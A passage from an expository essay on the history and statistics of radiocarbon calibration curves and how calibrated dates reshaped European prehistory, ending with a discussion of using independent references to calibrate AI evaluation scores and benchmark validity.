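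Clark's curve was smoother than Suess's and less smooth than Switsur's. He concluded that the "kinks and wobbles" in Suess's curve were "not justified statistically". Suess replied that kinks needed no statistical justification. Clark answered that he had tested his method, and that it would find kinks if they existed and measurement error did not swamp them. Given that condition, his analysis showed that the data were too poor to establish the kinks, but the kinks could still be real.

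Delegates at the 1976 international radiocarbon conference could not agree on a curve, and some archaeologists began to doubt the whole method. Better counters ended the dispute. By 1979 a laboratory in Groningen could measure modern carbon to within 0.13%, or about 10 years, and it found wiggles like Suess's in a 500-year section of floating German oak. Gordon Pearson in Belfast achieved a precision of about 20 years and found a saw-tooth pattern in Irish oak that repeated every 110 to 180 years. Researchers in Heidelberg found a similar rhythm in German oak from AD 200 to 800. In 1980 Minze Stuiver and Paul Quay explained how the Sun could cause these variations. An active Sun shields the Earth from cosmic rays, so less carbon-14 forms in the atmosphere. The production rates they calculated from tree rings matched the historical records of sunspots and auroras.

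So the wiggles existed, but Pearson also concluded that Suess's bristlecone measurements were too variable to identify them. Clark had therefore been right about the evidence, even though Suess was right about the atmosphere, and nobody in 1976 could have told whether Suess's intuition was correct.

### Laboratory offsets and the first agreed curve

More precise counters also exposed differences between laboratories. A laboratory's results can scatter more widely than its quoted errors allow, or they can all be too old or too young by a similar amount, and these two problems need different remedies.

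Stuiver's laboratory in Seattle checked for extra scatter by measuring 30 pairs of samples that had grown at the same time in different trees. It quoted an error of 12 years for each measurement. If that error had accounted for all the scatter, the differences within pairs would have had a standard deviation of about 17 years (12 × √2). The actual standard deviation was about 1.5 times as large, so in 1982 Stuiver multiplied the quoted error by 1.5, to 18 years.

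An error multiplier does not remove a constant shift, and some of the shifts were large. La Jolla's results on bristlecone pine differed by 37 years from Seattle's on sequoia and by 55 years from Seattle's on Douglas fir. Heidelberg's preliminary results on German oak differed by 58 years from Seattle's on sequoia. But Seattle and Belfast differed by only 2 ± 3 years over 53 pairs of samples, although they used different kinds of counter and trees from different continents. They could still have shared an error, but there were few obvious ways for that to happen.

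In 1982 a committee published a curve that pooled results from four laboratories. It did not adjust for shifts between the laboratories, but widened the uncertainty to allow for their disagreement. The curves that won general acceptance relied mainly on the agreement between the Seattle and Belfast laboratories. They used blocks of 20 rings and reached back to 2500 BC. The radiocarbon conference in Trondheim recommended them in 1985, the first time the field had officially agreed on a calibration, and they were published in 1986.

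Corrections for laboratory error could themselves be wrong. Before the 1993 update, the Seattle laboratory discovered that a change in procedure had let radon, a radioactive gas, into its samples, and it adjusted its old results. When it remeasured some of the wood, it found that the adjustment was twice as large as it should have been. The Belfast laboratory also revised its data for 1993, but three years later Gerry McCormac of Belfast presented evidence for the original figures. Nobody asked the conference to ratify the 1993 curve, and much of Europe never accepted it.

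### How IntCal builds the curve today

IntCal is short for international calibration, but according to Reimer the work became international only in 1998, when Stuiver made co-authors of some scientists who had complained that he was using their data without involving them. When Stuiver retired, Reimer and McCormac formed the IntCal Working Group, which met in 2002 to write down criteria for accepting data. In 2004 the group declined to recommend any curve beyond 26,000 years ago, because the older records disagreed too much. It published a comparison of those records, named NotCal04 to make clear that it was not for calibration. Researchers still used it to calibrate dates, including some from the painted cave of Chauvet.

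For IntCal20 the group considered 220 sets of tree-ring measurements. It drew a preliminary curve from all of them, calculated how far each set departed from it, and asked the laboratories about the sets that stood out. Most of these laboratories reported an unresolved problem with the measurements. The group then drew a second preliminary curve, examined the remaining doubtful sets and voted on them. A correct set would also stand out if most of the others shared an error. Asking the laboratory for a separate reason to reject its data reduces the risk of discarding a correct set but does not eliminate it.

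IntCal20 then fits the accepted data with Bayesian splines. The method balances closeness to the measurements against smoothness, the trade-off over which Suess and Clark disagreed. It also includes an error term for scatter beyond the quoted errors and allows for sudden jumps such as the one in AD 774. The earlier method, a random walk, had so many parameters that it ran extremely slowly. *The IntCal20 approach to radiocarbon calibration curve construction* (2020) adds that it was hard to check whether the program had explored all the possible curves.

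The program generates many curves, each a possible history of the atmosphere given the data. The published curve is their average in each calendar year, and its error reflects how much they differ. Muscheler, Adolphi and colleagues (2020), in *Testing and Improving the IntCal20 Calibration Curve with Independent Records*, warn against reading too much into the published curve's appearance. If the same sharp wiggle appears in every curve, but a few decades earlier or later in some than in others, the average shows a gentle bump.

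This matters most for dates before about 13,900 years ago, which the continuous tree-ring record doesn't reach. For that period IntCal20 depends largely on stalagmites, lake plants and marine sediments. The curve is smoother because the data are sparser, although atmospheric radiocarbon probably varied as much then as it has since. Muscheler and colleagues note that wiggles missing from the previous curve, IntCal13, could make material from about 14,700 years ago appear 500 years too young.

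They also tested IntCal20 against eruptions that had both a radiocarbon date and an age from another method. The curve was built without these pairs, so the test was fair. For the Towada eruption in Japan, nearly 16,000 years ago, the best estimates from radiocarbon and Greenland ice-core layer counts were about 100 years apart. For the Oruanui eruption in New Zealand, some 25,500 years ago, the gap was about 350 years. Both gaps were within the uncertainties. For an eruption in southern Italy, IntCal20 gave a range of 39,705 to 39,220 years before 1950, while argon dating of the rock gave 39,850 ± 140. These ranges narrowly fail to overlap, so either one of the stated uncertainties was too small or the curve is slightly off at that age.

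Bronk Ramsey points out that the change from one curve to the next has sometimes exceeded the older curve's stated error. The stated error can cover only the problems that the curve's makers know about. Doubling it everywhere would make every date less precise to protect against faults in a few unidentified periods, so he advises treating any curve as a work in progress.

### The conversion rule

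The curve gives one radiocarbon age for each calendar year, but it has no inverse because several calendar years can share a radiocarbon age. To find the possible calendar years, the first users drew horizontal lines from the upper and lower limits of the measurement to the curve and read off the years below the points where they met. Scifo and Dee (2025), in *Investigating classical χ2 test methods for high-precision calibration of radiocarbon measurements*, explain that this intercept method ignored the shape of the measurement error, in which values near the middle are more likely than values near the limits.

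Modern programs test each calendar year in turn. For a measured radiocarbon age r with error s, the probability of calendar year t is

p(t) ∝ prior(t) × 1/√(s² + c(t)²) × exp[ −(r − m(t))² / 2(s² + c(t)²) ]

Here m(t) is the curve's radiocarbon age for year t, and c(t) is the curve's error in that year. Everything after the prior is the normal density (the bell curve) with mean m(t) and variance s² + c(t)². It is high when the measurement is close to the curve and falls quickly as the gap grows. The squares of the two errors add because the errors are independent, so errors of 25 years in the measurement and 12 years in the curve give a combined error of about 28 years.

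The prior is what someone knew about the date before measuring. Most people who calibrate a single sample use a flat prior, which treats all calendar years as equally likely. The carbondate software package includes a version of the curve, *intcal20*, as a table of 9,501 rows covering the last 55,000 years. Each row gives a calendar age, a radiocarbon age and an error. A program applies the formula along the table and scales the results so that they add up to 1. It then collects years, starting with the most probable, until they account for 95.4% of the total. These years can form several separate ranges.

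### A measurement on a plateau and one on a slope

The curve is nearly flat between about 750 and 400 BC, a stretch called the Hallstatt plateau after an Iron Age culture of the period. Suppose a laboratory dates a seed to 2,450 ± 25 BP. The table below uses rounded IntCal20 values and a combined error of 28 years. A year has a weight of 1 if the curve matches the measurement exactly.

| Calendar year | Curve's radiocarbon age | Gap from 2,450 | Weight |
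|---|---|---|---|
| 800 BC | 2,620 | 170 | practically 0 |
| 700 BC | 2,460 | 10 | 0.94 |
| 600 BC | 2,510 | 60 | 0.10 |
| 500 BC | 2,430 | 20 | 0.77 |
| 400 BC | 2,370 | 80 | 0.02 |

The years 700 and 500 BC are almost equally good candidates for the seed's date, but 600 BC, halfway between them, is a poor one. A date of "600 BC, give or take a century" would therefore be centred on one of the less likely years. Repeating the calculation for every year gives a range of roughly 750 to 410 BC, with gaps.

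Now suppose the result is 2,600 ± 25 BP. The curve is steep here, just before the plateau, dropping from about 2,650 in 810 BC to about 2,540 in 770 BC, or nearly three radiocarbon years for each calendar year. A combined error of 28 radiocarbon years corresponds to only about 10 calendar years, and the 95% range is roughly 810 to 770 BC. The laboratory work was equally good in both cases, but the first date spans about 340 years and the second about 40.

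The difference comes from changes in the level of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. During the plateau, the level was falling at close to the rate of radioactive decay, about 1% every 80 years. Older wood started with more carbon-14 but has lost more, so wood from the whole period contains nearly the same amount today. In the decades before the plateau, the level was rising. Younger wood from those decades started with more carbon-14 and has lost less, which spreads the radiocarbon ages apart.

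More precise measurement helps little on the plateau. Two unrelated samples with the same radiocarbon age illustrate this. XRONOS's *GrN-17505* (2022), a database record for a piece of charcoal, gives an age of 2,440 ± 50 BP and calibrated ranges that run from 756 to 405 BC. A sample in RADON, a database at Kiel University, has an age of 2,440 ± 35 BP and ranges that run from 752 to 407 BC. To reduce the error from 50 to 35 years just by counting more atoms or decays, a laboratory has to count about twice as many. Here that would shorten the overall span by 6 years and slightly widen the gaps between the ranges.

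Bronk Ramsey notes that plateaus, the flat sections of the curve, take up much more of the timescale than steep sections, so a single sample often calibrates to a range of a century or two, however precisely the laboratory measured it. The eruption of Thera, a volcano in the Aegean, is a well-known example. Heaton, Bard and colleagues, in *Extreme Solar Storms and the Quest for Exact Dating with Radiocarbon*, give the average of its key samples as 3,350 ± 10 BP. Archaeologists still argue about the calendar date, even though that error is unusually small.

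Other evidence can narrow the range through the prior. If excavators are certain that the floor beneath the seed was laid after 600 BC, the prior for earlier years is zero and the range shrinks to the years after 600 BC. But on a plateau, the measurement is unlikely to show that a prior is wrong. If the floor is a century older than the excavators think, a result of 2,450 ± 25 BP will not reveal it.

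### Wiggle matching

The wiggle matching that places floating chronologies can also date a single beam whose age falls on the plateau, if the beam has many rings. Suppose the outermost ring gives 2,450 ± 25 BP, so it could easily have grown in either 700 or 500 BC. The laboratory then measures a ring that grew 100 years earlier. That ring grew in either 800 BC, which should give an age of about 2,620 BP, or 600 BC, which should give about 2,510 BP. A result of 2,500 ± 25 BP makes 500 BC several thousand times more likely than 700 BC for the outermost ring.

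The formula barely changes. For each possible year of the outermost ring, the program works out the year of every other ring, calculates the normal density for each, and multiplies the densities together. A year that fits one ring by chance will usually fit the others badly, which makes the product small.

Scifo and Dee used simulations to find out which rings are best to measure. They invented sequences of rings with known dates in each of the 19 centuries up to 1900, generated measurements with errors of 20 years, and calibrated them against IntCal20. The sequences spanned 10, 25 or 50 years, with a sample from every ring, every second ring or every fifth, and they repeated this 40 times. Ten measurements spread over 50 years would cost a laboratory about the same as ten on consecutive rings, but they gave much narrower date ranges because the longer sequence covers more of the curve's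 shape.

With enough rings, the 95% range can be about a tenth of the error of a single measurement, according to Bronk Ramsey. The wiggles in the calibration curve make single samples ambiguous, but they also allow some wood to be dated to within a few years. If atmospheric radiocarbon had been constant, the curve would be a straight line with no pattern to match. Seeds and most bones can't benefit directly because they don't contain a countable series of years. Wiggle matching also doesn't remove a constant laboratory offset, so if every ring comes out 20 years too old, the best fit may be in the wrong place.

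### Samples from the south and from the sea

The formula assumes that the sample took its carbon from the same air as the trees behind the curve. In 1970 researchers at Groningen reported that Southern Hemisphere wood grown around 1835 contained 0.45% less carbon-14 than northern wood of the same age. This difference makes southern wood look about 36 years too old. SHCal20, the southern counterpart of IntCal20, allows for the difference but is based on much less data. Heaton and colleagues count 2,091 southern tree-ring measurements, in four separate periods, compared with 10,713 for IntCal20. Outside those periods, SHCal20 is essentially the northern curve shifted by 36 ± 27 years. Heaton and colleagues advise care in using SHCal20's short-term wiggles, because most of them come from northern trees.

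The old carbon in seawater requires a larger correction. A mussel and a twig that died in the same year can have radiocarbon ages about 400 years apart. The difference varies from place to place and over time, so researchers calibrate shells using a curve for the average surface ocean, then add a local correction called ΔR. To find ΔR for a coast, they measure shells collected there in a known year, before nuclear tests added carbon-14 to the environment.

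Unlike IntCal20's tree-ring section, the current ocean curve, *Marine20*, comes mostly from a model. It averages 500 simulations of the global carbon cycle, driven by possible histories of the atmosphere from IntCal20 and by carbon dioxide levels from ice cores. An error in IntCal20 can therefore carry over into Marine20, so agreement between the two curves is weak evidence for either. The model does not represent changes in sea ice, upwelling and gas exchange near the poles, so its makers say the curve is unsuitable for polar waters. Marine20 also has a larger average difference in radiocarbon age between the ocean and the atmosphere than earlier versions did, so a ΔR calculated for an older curve will give wrong dates with it and must be recalculated.

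The bones of someone who ate a lot of sea fish contain carbon from both land and sea, so neither the land curve nor the sea curve alone is right for them. An archaeologist has to estimate the proportion of marine carbon from other evidence, and an error in that estimate causes an error in the date.

### Why laboratories publish the uncorrected age

Every curve is provisional, so the calibrated date is too. The radiocarbon age changes only if the laboratory finds a mistake in its own work. Stuiver and Polach's rule of always reporting the conventional age therefore lets anyone recalculate an old calibrated date. XRONOS stores the charcoal's age, 2,440 ± 50, in its own field and lists the calibrated ranges separately with the name of the curve. When a new curve appears, a database can rerun the formula on every age it holds.

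A calibrated range is much less useful without the original radiocarbon age. Several combinations of age and error can lead to similar ranges, especially on a plateau, so a reader can't reliably work backwards. Updates to the calibration curve sometimes change dates enough to matter. Reimer reports that moving from IntCal13 to IntCal20 made some dates between 34,000 and 42,000 years ago up to 700 years older, and some between 42,000 and 50,000 years ago more than 1,000 years younger. Modern humans arrived in Neanderthal Europe during those periods, so such shifts affect estimates of how long the two groups overlapped. Researchers could revise those estimates from the original radiocarbon ages without remeasuring the bones.

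The data behind the curve are also open. IntCal publishes every curve since 2004 and the measurements used in IntCal20 on its *Data* page, where it also invites new submissions. Bronk Ramsey, Adolphi and colleagues (2024), in *DEVELOPMENT of the INTCAL DATABASE*, describe a restructured database that should make new curves quicker to produce.

IntCal20 is still the current curve. A group chaired by Bronk Ramsey is preparing its successor, but IntCal's *Working group* page gives no release date. The group has many new single-year measurements to add, including several of the sudden jumps in carbon-14, which IntCal20 tends to spread over more than one year. Reimer expected the statistical method to stay much the same. She suggested that in the longer term, programs could calibrate a series of rings against many of the individual possible curves instead of their average, and regions with enough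 tree-ring data could have their own curves.

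## What the corrected dates changed in European prehistory

### Dates borrowed from Egypt

Before radiocarbon, archaeologists had calendar dates for Egypt and parts of the Near East, where written records survive, but almost none for prehistoric Europe. They used the Egyptian dates to date European sites by tracing contacts between regions. Good archaeological evidence connected Egypt with the Bronze Age Aegean, but further away they relied mostly on resemblances. If a tomb in Spain looked like one in Crete, they assumed the Spanish tomb was a copy and therefore younger. *Dating and Chronology*, an encyclopedia article, notes that they generally added some time for the new technology to catch on.

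Oscar Montelius in Sweden and Gordon Childe in Britain built the most influential versions of this scheme, in which monument building and metalworking spread from the Near East. Childe thought that missionaries or prospectors had carried a religion along the coasts of western Europe (Schulz Paulsson, 2019, *Radiocarbon dates and Bayesian modeling support maritime diffusion model for megaliths*). He thought their converts built the megaliths, which are very large standing stones and the tombs and temples made from such stones.

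Archaeologists had used the theory to obtain these dates, so the dates could not test it. According to *We're All Cultural Historians Now* (Griffiths, 2017), Childe had two possible chronologies for Neolithic Europe in 1938. He rejected the one that made the European finds older than their Near Eastern counterparts, on the principle that Europe always lagged behind. He knew how weak the dates were. In the last lines he wrote, quoted in *Wessex without Mycenae* (1968), he described the starting date of central Europe's Early Bronze Age as barely the most likely of several "perfectly possible guesses ranging over five centuries".

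### What radiocarbon had changed before calibration

The first radiocarbon dates for Neolithic Europe were about a thousand years earlier than archaeologists expected, according to Renfrew (1970), in *The Tree-Ring Calibration of Radiocarbon*. In 1959 the prehistorian Stuart Piggott called the new chronology around Stonehenge "archaeologically unacceptable". By 1970 most of his colleagues had accepted such dates, which were uncalibrated and so still too young.

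Griffiths credits these early dates with ending the theory that the Neolithic tombs of north-west Europe derived from Mediterranean ones. Colin Renfrew, the British archaeologist who did most to apply the tree-ring correction to prehistory, thought calibration had more radical consequences. Which had the greater effect depends on the period. In *Thoughts on radiocarbon dating* (MacKie, Collis and colleagues, 1971), John Collis judged that calibration changed the new picture of the Neolithic very little and mainly affected the origins of copper and bronze working. Uncalibrated dates for the Early Bronze Age were only slightly earlier than the traditional ones, so an Aegean origin still seemed possible until calibration moved the dates back several centuries.

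### The fault line

Renfrew had begun to doubt the supposed links before he had calibrated dates. His doctoral thesis was on the Cyclades, the Aegean islands through which influences had supposedly passed to Spain and the Balkans, and he didn't find the objects very similar. Around 1967 a colleague showed him a paper by Hans Suess with radiocarbon measurements of bristlecone pine, in which wood that grew around 3000 BC gave dates 500 or 600 years too young. In his interview *Developing my theory on Cycladic cultures and radiocarbon dating*, Renfrew explains why this correction had opposite effects in different regions.

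In the Aegean, the correction brought radiocarbon dates closer to those based on links with the Near East. If those links dated a layer at Troy to 2500 BC but radiocarbon dated it to 2200 BC, adding a few centuries removed most of the discrepancy. In Britain, Spain and the Balkans, radiocarbon dates were already earlier than the traditional ones, so the same correction widened the gap.

Renfrew compared the result to a geological fault, where layers that once lined up have slipped past each other. Egypt and the Aegean kept their historical dates, so the links between them held. North and west of the Aegean, the corrected dates were earlier, by almost 1,000 years in places, which broke the supposed links from those regions to the Aegean and Egypt.

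The pyramids illustrate how the older comparison had gone wrong. In the table below, the Breton tomb is invented and the figures are rounded:

| | Historical date | Uncalibrated radiocarbon date | Calibrated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian pyramid | 2600 BC | 2100 BC | 2600 BC |
| Breton tomb | none | 2400 BC | 2950 BC |

The tomb is 350 years older than the pyramid, but comparing the tomb's uncalibrated radiocarbon date with the pyramid's historical date makes the tomb look 200 years younger. The order comes out wrong because only the tomb's date is uncorrected. Comparing the uncalibrated radiocarbon dates of both would have given the right order, because both were too young by similar amounts.

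### The revised dates

The older dates below are approximate because archaeologists disagreed about them. The last column gives current estimates, except for the Wessex figure, which is Renfrew's.

| | Older date | Supposed source | Revised date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megalithic tombs in Brittany | About 2500 BC or later | Egypt and Minoan Crete | From the fifth millennium BC |
| Temples of Malta | About 2000 to 1500 BC | Minoan Crete | About 3600 to 2500 BC |
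| Copper working in the Balkans | After about 3000 BC | Troy and the Cyclades | Smelting by about 5000 BC |
| Wessex culture, known for rich Early Bronze Age burials in southern England | About 1500 BC | Mycenae in Greece | Under way by 1800 BC |

Some of these shifts are much larger than 1,000 years. Calibration accounts for well under 1,000 years of each, and the rest comes from the earlier radiocarbon dates and from decades of new finds and better samples. The date of Stonehenge has also changed. According to Renfrew in *Carbon dating pushed back the timeline*, Piggott had dated its main phase to around 1450 BC by comparison with Mycenae. Archaeologists now date its largest stones to about 2500 BC, roughly 900 years before the earliest rich graves at Mycenae.

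The new order meant that archaeologists had to answer a question the old theory had let them avoid, which was why people in Brittany had built tombs and people in the Balkans had smelted copper so early if neither had learned from the eastern Mediterranean. Renfrew's *A chronology based on radiocarbon dates* describes how his interest then moved from the dates to the causes of change within societies.

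### Why some archaeologists held back

Collis objected that Renfrew's argument required three assumptions that nobody had yet established: that radiocarbon dates were comparable with historical ones, that radiocarbon dates from different regions were comparable with each other, and that a correction based on Californian trees applied in Europe. He had some evidence for his doubts. Kauri wood from New Zealand gave a noticeably different curve. When Suess fitted wood from Auvernier, a Neolithic site in Switzerland, to the bristlecone curve, nearly all twelve measurements fell on the low side. The botanist Alan Smith added that cosmic rays might have formed carbon-14 inside the bristlecones because the trees grew at high altitude. This would have made their wood look too young and exaggerated the correction.

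Renfrew replied that an altitude effect could not explain the whole discrepancy, and that there was no obvious reason for it to have stopped after 800 BC. He accepted that calibrated dates might still be wrong by a century or two. But his conclusions about the Balkans and the Atlantic coast depended only on the general size of the correction, which was as much as seven centuries. Physicists widely agreed on that size, even though they disagreed about the wiggles.

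He was right to proceed, although Collis was also right to ask for long tree-ring sequences from elsewhere. The Irish and German oaks later provided them, and confirmed the large correction at low altitude and in Europe. Researchers have since measured regional differences, such as the 36 years between the hemispheres, but these are far too small to remove the fault line.

### What survived, and what did not

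Euan MacKie argued in the same exchange that, for most purposes, a site's exact calendar date mattered less than its age relative to other sites. If radiocarbon dates from one period were all too young by about the same amount, the order of events would stay the same after correction. The order largely held within Britain or Bulgaria, where archaeologists could keep most of their sequences of pottery and tombs and move them earlier as a block.

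Renfrew agreed, except for comparisons with regions that had historical dates, as in the pyramid example, and for the lengths of periods, which were distorted because the correction varies with age. MacKie put the start of the British Neolithic at 3500 BC in radiocarbon years and about 4200 BC in calendar years, whereas dates around 800 BC needed almost no correction. The interval between them was therefore about 3,400 years rather than the 2,700 given by radiocarbon. Estimating how many generations had used a communal tomb required the calendar figure.

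Radiocarbon dates can also fail to show the order of events within a region where the calibration curve is flat or doubles back, as MacKie recognised. Renfrew later met this problem in his own work on Orkney. In 1979 he argued from radiocarbon dates that two kinds of Neolithic pottery, Unstan Ware and Grooved Ware, had been in use together between about 3300 and 3000 BC. He revised this view in 2000 because the curve has a plateau in that period (Sheridan and Watkins, 2025, *Professor Andrew Colin Renfrew, Lord Renfrew of Kaimsthorn*). He now thought that Grooved Ware had replaced Unstan Ware around 3200 BC. Archaeologists still disagree about whether the two overlapped.

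### Whether the megaliths had one origin

If the Breton tombs are older than the pyramids, the idea of building them did not come from the pyramids. It could still have spread from Brittany to Ireland, or from some other part of western Europe to Brittany. Renfrew proposed instead that people had started building megaliths independently in several places, including Portugal, Andalusia, Brittany and Denmark. This became the dominant view, but it needed further evidence, because the corrected dates had ruled out only a spread from the east.

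Bettina Schulz Paulsson, an archaeologist at the University of Gothenburg, tested it with 2,410 radiocarbon dates from megaliths, earlier monuments and other sites of the same period. She narrowed the range of each calibrated date with Bayesian models, which also take other evidence into account. For example, if one burial lies beneath another, the model excludes any combination of dates that makes the lower burial younger.

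Schulz Paulsson's results dated the first megalithic graves to between 4794 and 3986 BC. These graves appeared in north-west France, Catalonia, Corsica, Sardinia and a few other areas, most probably within 200 or 300 years of each other. Tombs with an entrance, which people could reopen for later burials, became common along the Atlantic coast in the first half of the fourth millennium BC and reached Scandinavia in the second half. She concluded that megaliths had spread by sea in three phases, starting from north-west France. In her view, Childe's generation had been right that megaliths spread by sea, but had the wrong starting point and direction.

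The radiocarbon dates do not establish that starting point on their own. None of the earliest megalithic chambers in Brittany has a radiocarbon date. Schulz Paulsson dated them by their grave goods, which resemble objects from other sites, and got a range of 4794 to 3999 BC. Her range for the early graves in Catalonia is 4722 to 4068 BC, which lies inside the Breton one, so either region could have been first. She argues for France because it is the only region where she found large monuments that predated the megaliths, including earthen graves up to 280 metres long in the Paris Basin, and structures that looked like intermediate steps. This is reasonable evidence, but it is an argument from the development of a style, the same general kind of argument that misled Montelius. Unlike Montelius, she had radiocarbon dates for the earthen graves, which place the first burial between 5061 and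 4858 BC.

The evidence that megaliths spread by sea is also indirect. Most are near coasts, their designs are similar, and they appear in one region after another. People copying their neighbours would produce this pattern. But if farming communities tended to build such tombs once they had reached a certain size, and reached it later in the north, the starting dates could follow a similar sequence without any copying. The shared details of design are stronger evidence against this alternative than the dates are.

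Michael Parker Pearson, a Stonehenge specialist in London, told EarthSky that the study "demonstrates absolutely" that Brittany was the origin. He was more cautious in a news story reposted by Paleontologia Geral (2019), where he accepted north-west France as the first centre but thought some later cultures might have developed the idea independently. Karl-Göran Sjögren, a colleague of Schulz Paulsson's at Gothenburg, thought someone might still find earlier megaliths elsewhere.

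Better dates have since come from the Spanish coast. Vijande-Vila, Díaz-Zorita Bonilla and colleagues (2022), in *At the beginnings of the funerary Megalithism in Iberia*, dated a cemetery near Cádiz to about 4300 to 3800 BC, using human bone and correcting for the seafood in people's diets. The earliest and most monumental graves contained prestige objects, some made of exotic materials such as amber. The presence of these materials supports contact by sea, although trade in amber does not show where the builders learned to make tombs.

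### Wessex and Mycenae again

In 1968 Renfrew put about 300 years between the Wessex burials and the Shaft Graves, the rich early burials at Mycenae. He dated Wessex by calibrated radiocarbon and Mycenae by historical links. This comparison was much better than one using uncalibrated dates, but it still assumed that the two methods agreed in the Aegean.

The chapter *Wessex and Mycenae* compares radiocarbon dates from both regions and finds a gap of 100 years or less. Part of Renfrew's 300-year gap therefore came from a disagreement between dating methods. The smaller gap makes direct contact plausible again, and the chapter points to amber beads of the same unusual form in Britain and Greece, as well as similar goldwork. The old theory still fails, because Wessex comes first and Stonehenge is far too old to have had Mycenaean builders.

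### The eruption of Thera

The same disagreement affects the date of the eruption of Thera, which buried the Bronze Age town of Akrotiri. Archaeologists traditionally dated the eruption to the late 16th century BC, or around 1500 BC, from pottery and other links with Egypt. Ash from the eruption marks the same moment at sites across the region, so changing its date shifts much of the Aegean chronology. In 2006 two teams used radiocarbon to date the eruption to the late 17th century BC. Science Spot reported that this made the Aegean cultures of the time about a century older and made earlier proposals of 1650 or 1645 BC less likely.

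In 2018 a team led by Charlotte Pearson at the University of Arizona measured single rings of Irish oak and bristlecone pine from 1700 to 1500 BC. For part of this period, the rings' radiocarbon ages were older than those on the existing curve, so samples from the eruption could also fit the 16th century. The revised curve, IntCal20, includes such measurements and allows dates in both the 17th and 16th centuries.

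Researchers have since narrowed the possible dates with other evidence. Chemical analysis of volcanic glass in Greenland ice has shown that a large eruption in 1628 BC, long a popular candidate, took place in Alaska. The remaining candidates in the ice record lie between about 1611 and 1538 BC. In 2025 Hendrik Bruins and Johannes van der Plicht compared radiocarbon dates for the eruption with radiocarbon dates for Egyptian objects from around the reign of Ahmose, the first king of the New Kingdom, and found that the eruption was earlier. Because both sets of dates come from radiocarbon, this result depends much less on the exact shape of the calibration curve. It is strong evidence against a date around 1500 BC, but the year of the eruption is still unknown.

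### Neanderthals and modern humans

For much older sites, a curve revision can change the length of a period considerably. Modern humans settled in Europe by about 45,000 years ago, and Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago. IntCal20 moved some dates at the two ends of this interval closer together. For example, if the old curve put the arrival of modern humans at 46,000 years ago and the last Neanderthals at 40,000, moving the first date 1,000 years later and the second 700 years earlier would reduce the overlap from 6,000 years to 4,300.

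The cause was a weakening of the Earth's magnetic field, which reached its low point about 41,000 years ago. More cosmic rays reached the atmosphere, and carbon-14 levels rose for several thousand years. A rising level spreads radiocarbon ages apart, as on the steep part of the curve before the Hallstatt plateau. Between about 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, radiocarbon ages change almost twice as fast as calendar ages, so a gap of 2,000 radiocarbon years may represent little more than 1,000 calendar years. IntCal13 had captured only part of this effect.

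Contamination can cause much larger errors at this age. A bone with a true radiocarbon age of 45,000 years has less than 0.4% of the modern level of carbon-14. If 1% of its carbon is modern, from a source such as glue or groundwater, the laboratory will get an age of about 34,500. Some apparently late Neanderthals, including those from Spy in Belgium, proved to be thousands of years older when laboratories purified the bone more thoroughly. No calibration curve can correct this error, because it comes from the sample and differs from one bone to the next.

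## Choosing an independent reference for an AI score

Tree rings could correct radiocarbon dates because they gave the age of the same wood by a method with different faults. To correct an AI score in the same way, evaluators need cases where they have established what a model can do, or tends to do, without relying on the evaluation they want to calibrate. The history of radiocarbon suggests five tests for such a reference.

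### Five tests for a reference

The reference must concern the same quantity as the score. A tree ring meets this requirement because it took in its carbon in the year given by the ring count. A medical exam is not a suitable reference for how well a model would do a doctor's job because, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) points out, passing exams is only a small part of what doctors do.

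The reference's errors must be independent of the score's errors. Libby distrusted the Egyptian dates because one mistake in the king lists would shift many of them together. AI results can depend on each other in a similar way. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 71 quantitative results on AI progress and found that 52 came from one programme, run by the research organisation METR. A fault in that programme's tasks or methods could bias all 52, so Costa does not treat them as independent replications.

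Evaluators also need to know how large the reference's own error is. The 41-year gap in the Hohenheim oak record went into the 1993 calibration curve because nobody had noticed it. When the reference is a set of expert verdicts, evaluators usually check how often the experts agree. But 26 of 55 papers on AI agents that Caban surveyed gave no measure of agreement between raters that allowed for chance.

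The reference must cover the range where people will use the correction. Arnold and Libby's samples of known age went back 4,600 years, and their instruments could detect the error only in older samples. In AI evaluation, the newest models and the hardest tasks usually matter most, but they have the fewest reference cases.

Finally, the reference must stay valid over time. A tree ring from 5259 BC will always be from that year, and laboratories can remeasure it with better instruments. A record of what a model did in 2024 also remains true, but it may be a poor guide to a model released in 2026.

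### How six possible references compare

| Reference | Same quantity? | Independent errors? | Own error known? | Range | Valid over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert verdicts on a model's outputs | Yes, for the quality of those outputs | Mostly, if experts cannot see the score | Yes, if several experts judge each output | Work that experts can judge | Until standards or outputs change |
| Human working time on the same tasks | Only for difficulty to people | Partly, since the tasks are the same | Roughly, from repeated timings | Weak for very long tasks | Until people's tools change |
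| Controlled trials of work with and without AI | Yes, for usefulness at that work | Yes | Yes, from the random assignment | The jobs in the trial | Until models or working habits change |
| Computer-checked proofs | Yes, for the correctness of a proof | Yes | Very small, if the theorem is stated correctly | Mathematics and some software | Yes |
| Observed deployment | Yes, for behaviour in use | Partly, if AI also detects the incidents | Seldom, because some incidents go unnoticed | Weak for rare events | Until the model or its users change |
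| Planted properties | Only if they resemble natural ones | Yes, because the trainers know the answer | Partly, since the training may not fully work | Properties that trainers can plant | Uncertain for new models |

Computer-checked proofs are the closest counterpart to tree rings as an independent reference. A mathematician or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. Confident writing may raise an AI grader's score but has no effect on the proof checker. To calibrate a grader that marks ordinary written proofs, evaluators could collect proofs that also exist in a checked version and count how often the grader rejects them. The main remaining risk is that someone mistranslated the theorem into the formal language, so the program checked a proof of something else.

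This reference can't show that a proof is wrong. A written proof may be correct even if nobody has managed to produce a checked version of it, so evaluators need a different source of proofs that are certainly wrong. A correction based on proofs would also be no use for a grader that marks legal advice.

### What benchmark developers offer as evidence

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property that its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for properties such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and they look for several kinds of evidence:

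- **Content validity:** the tasks represent all the important parts of the property.
- **Criterion validity:** scores match an outside measure, such as later performance at work.
- **Convergent validity:** different tests of the same property agree.
- **Discriminant validity:** tests of different properties agree less than tests of the same one.

Criterion validity is the type of validity that requires an outside record. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark developers provide any evidence of validity. They searched the proceedings of six leading AI conferences, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and recruited 29 experts to review the remaining 445 benchmarks.

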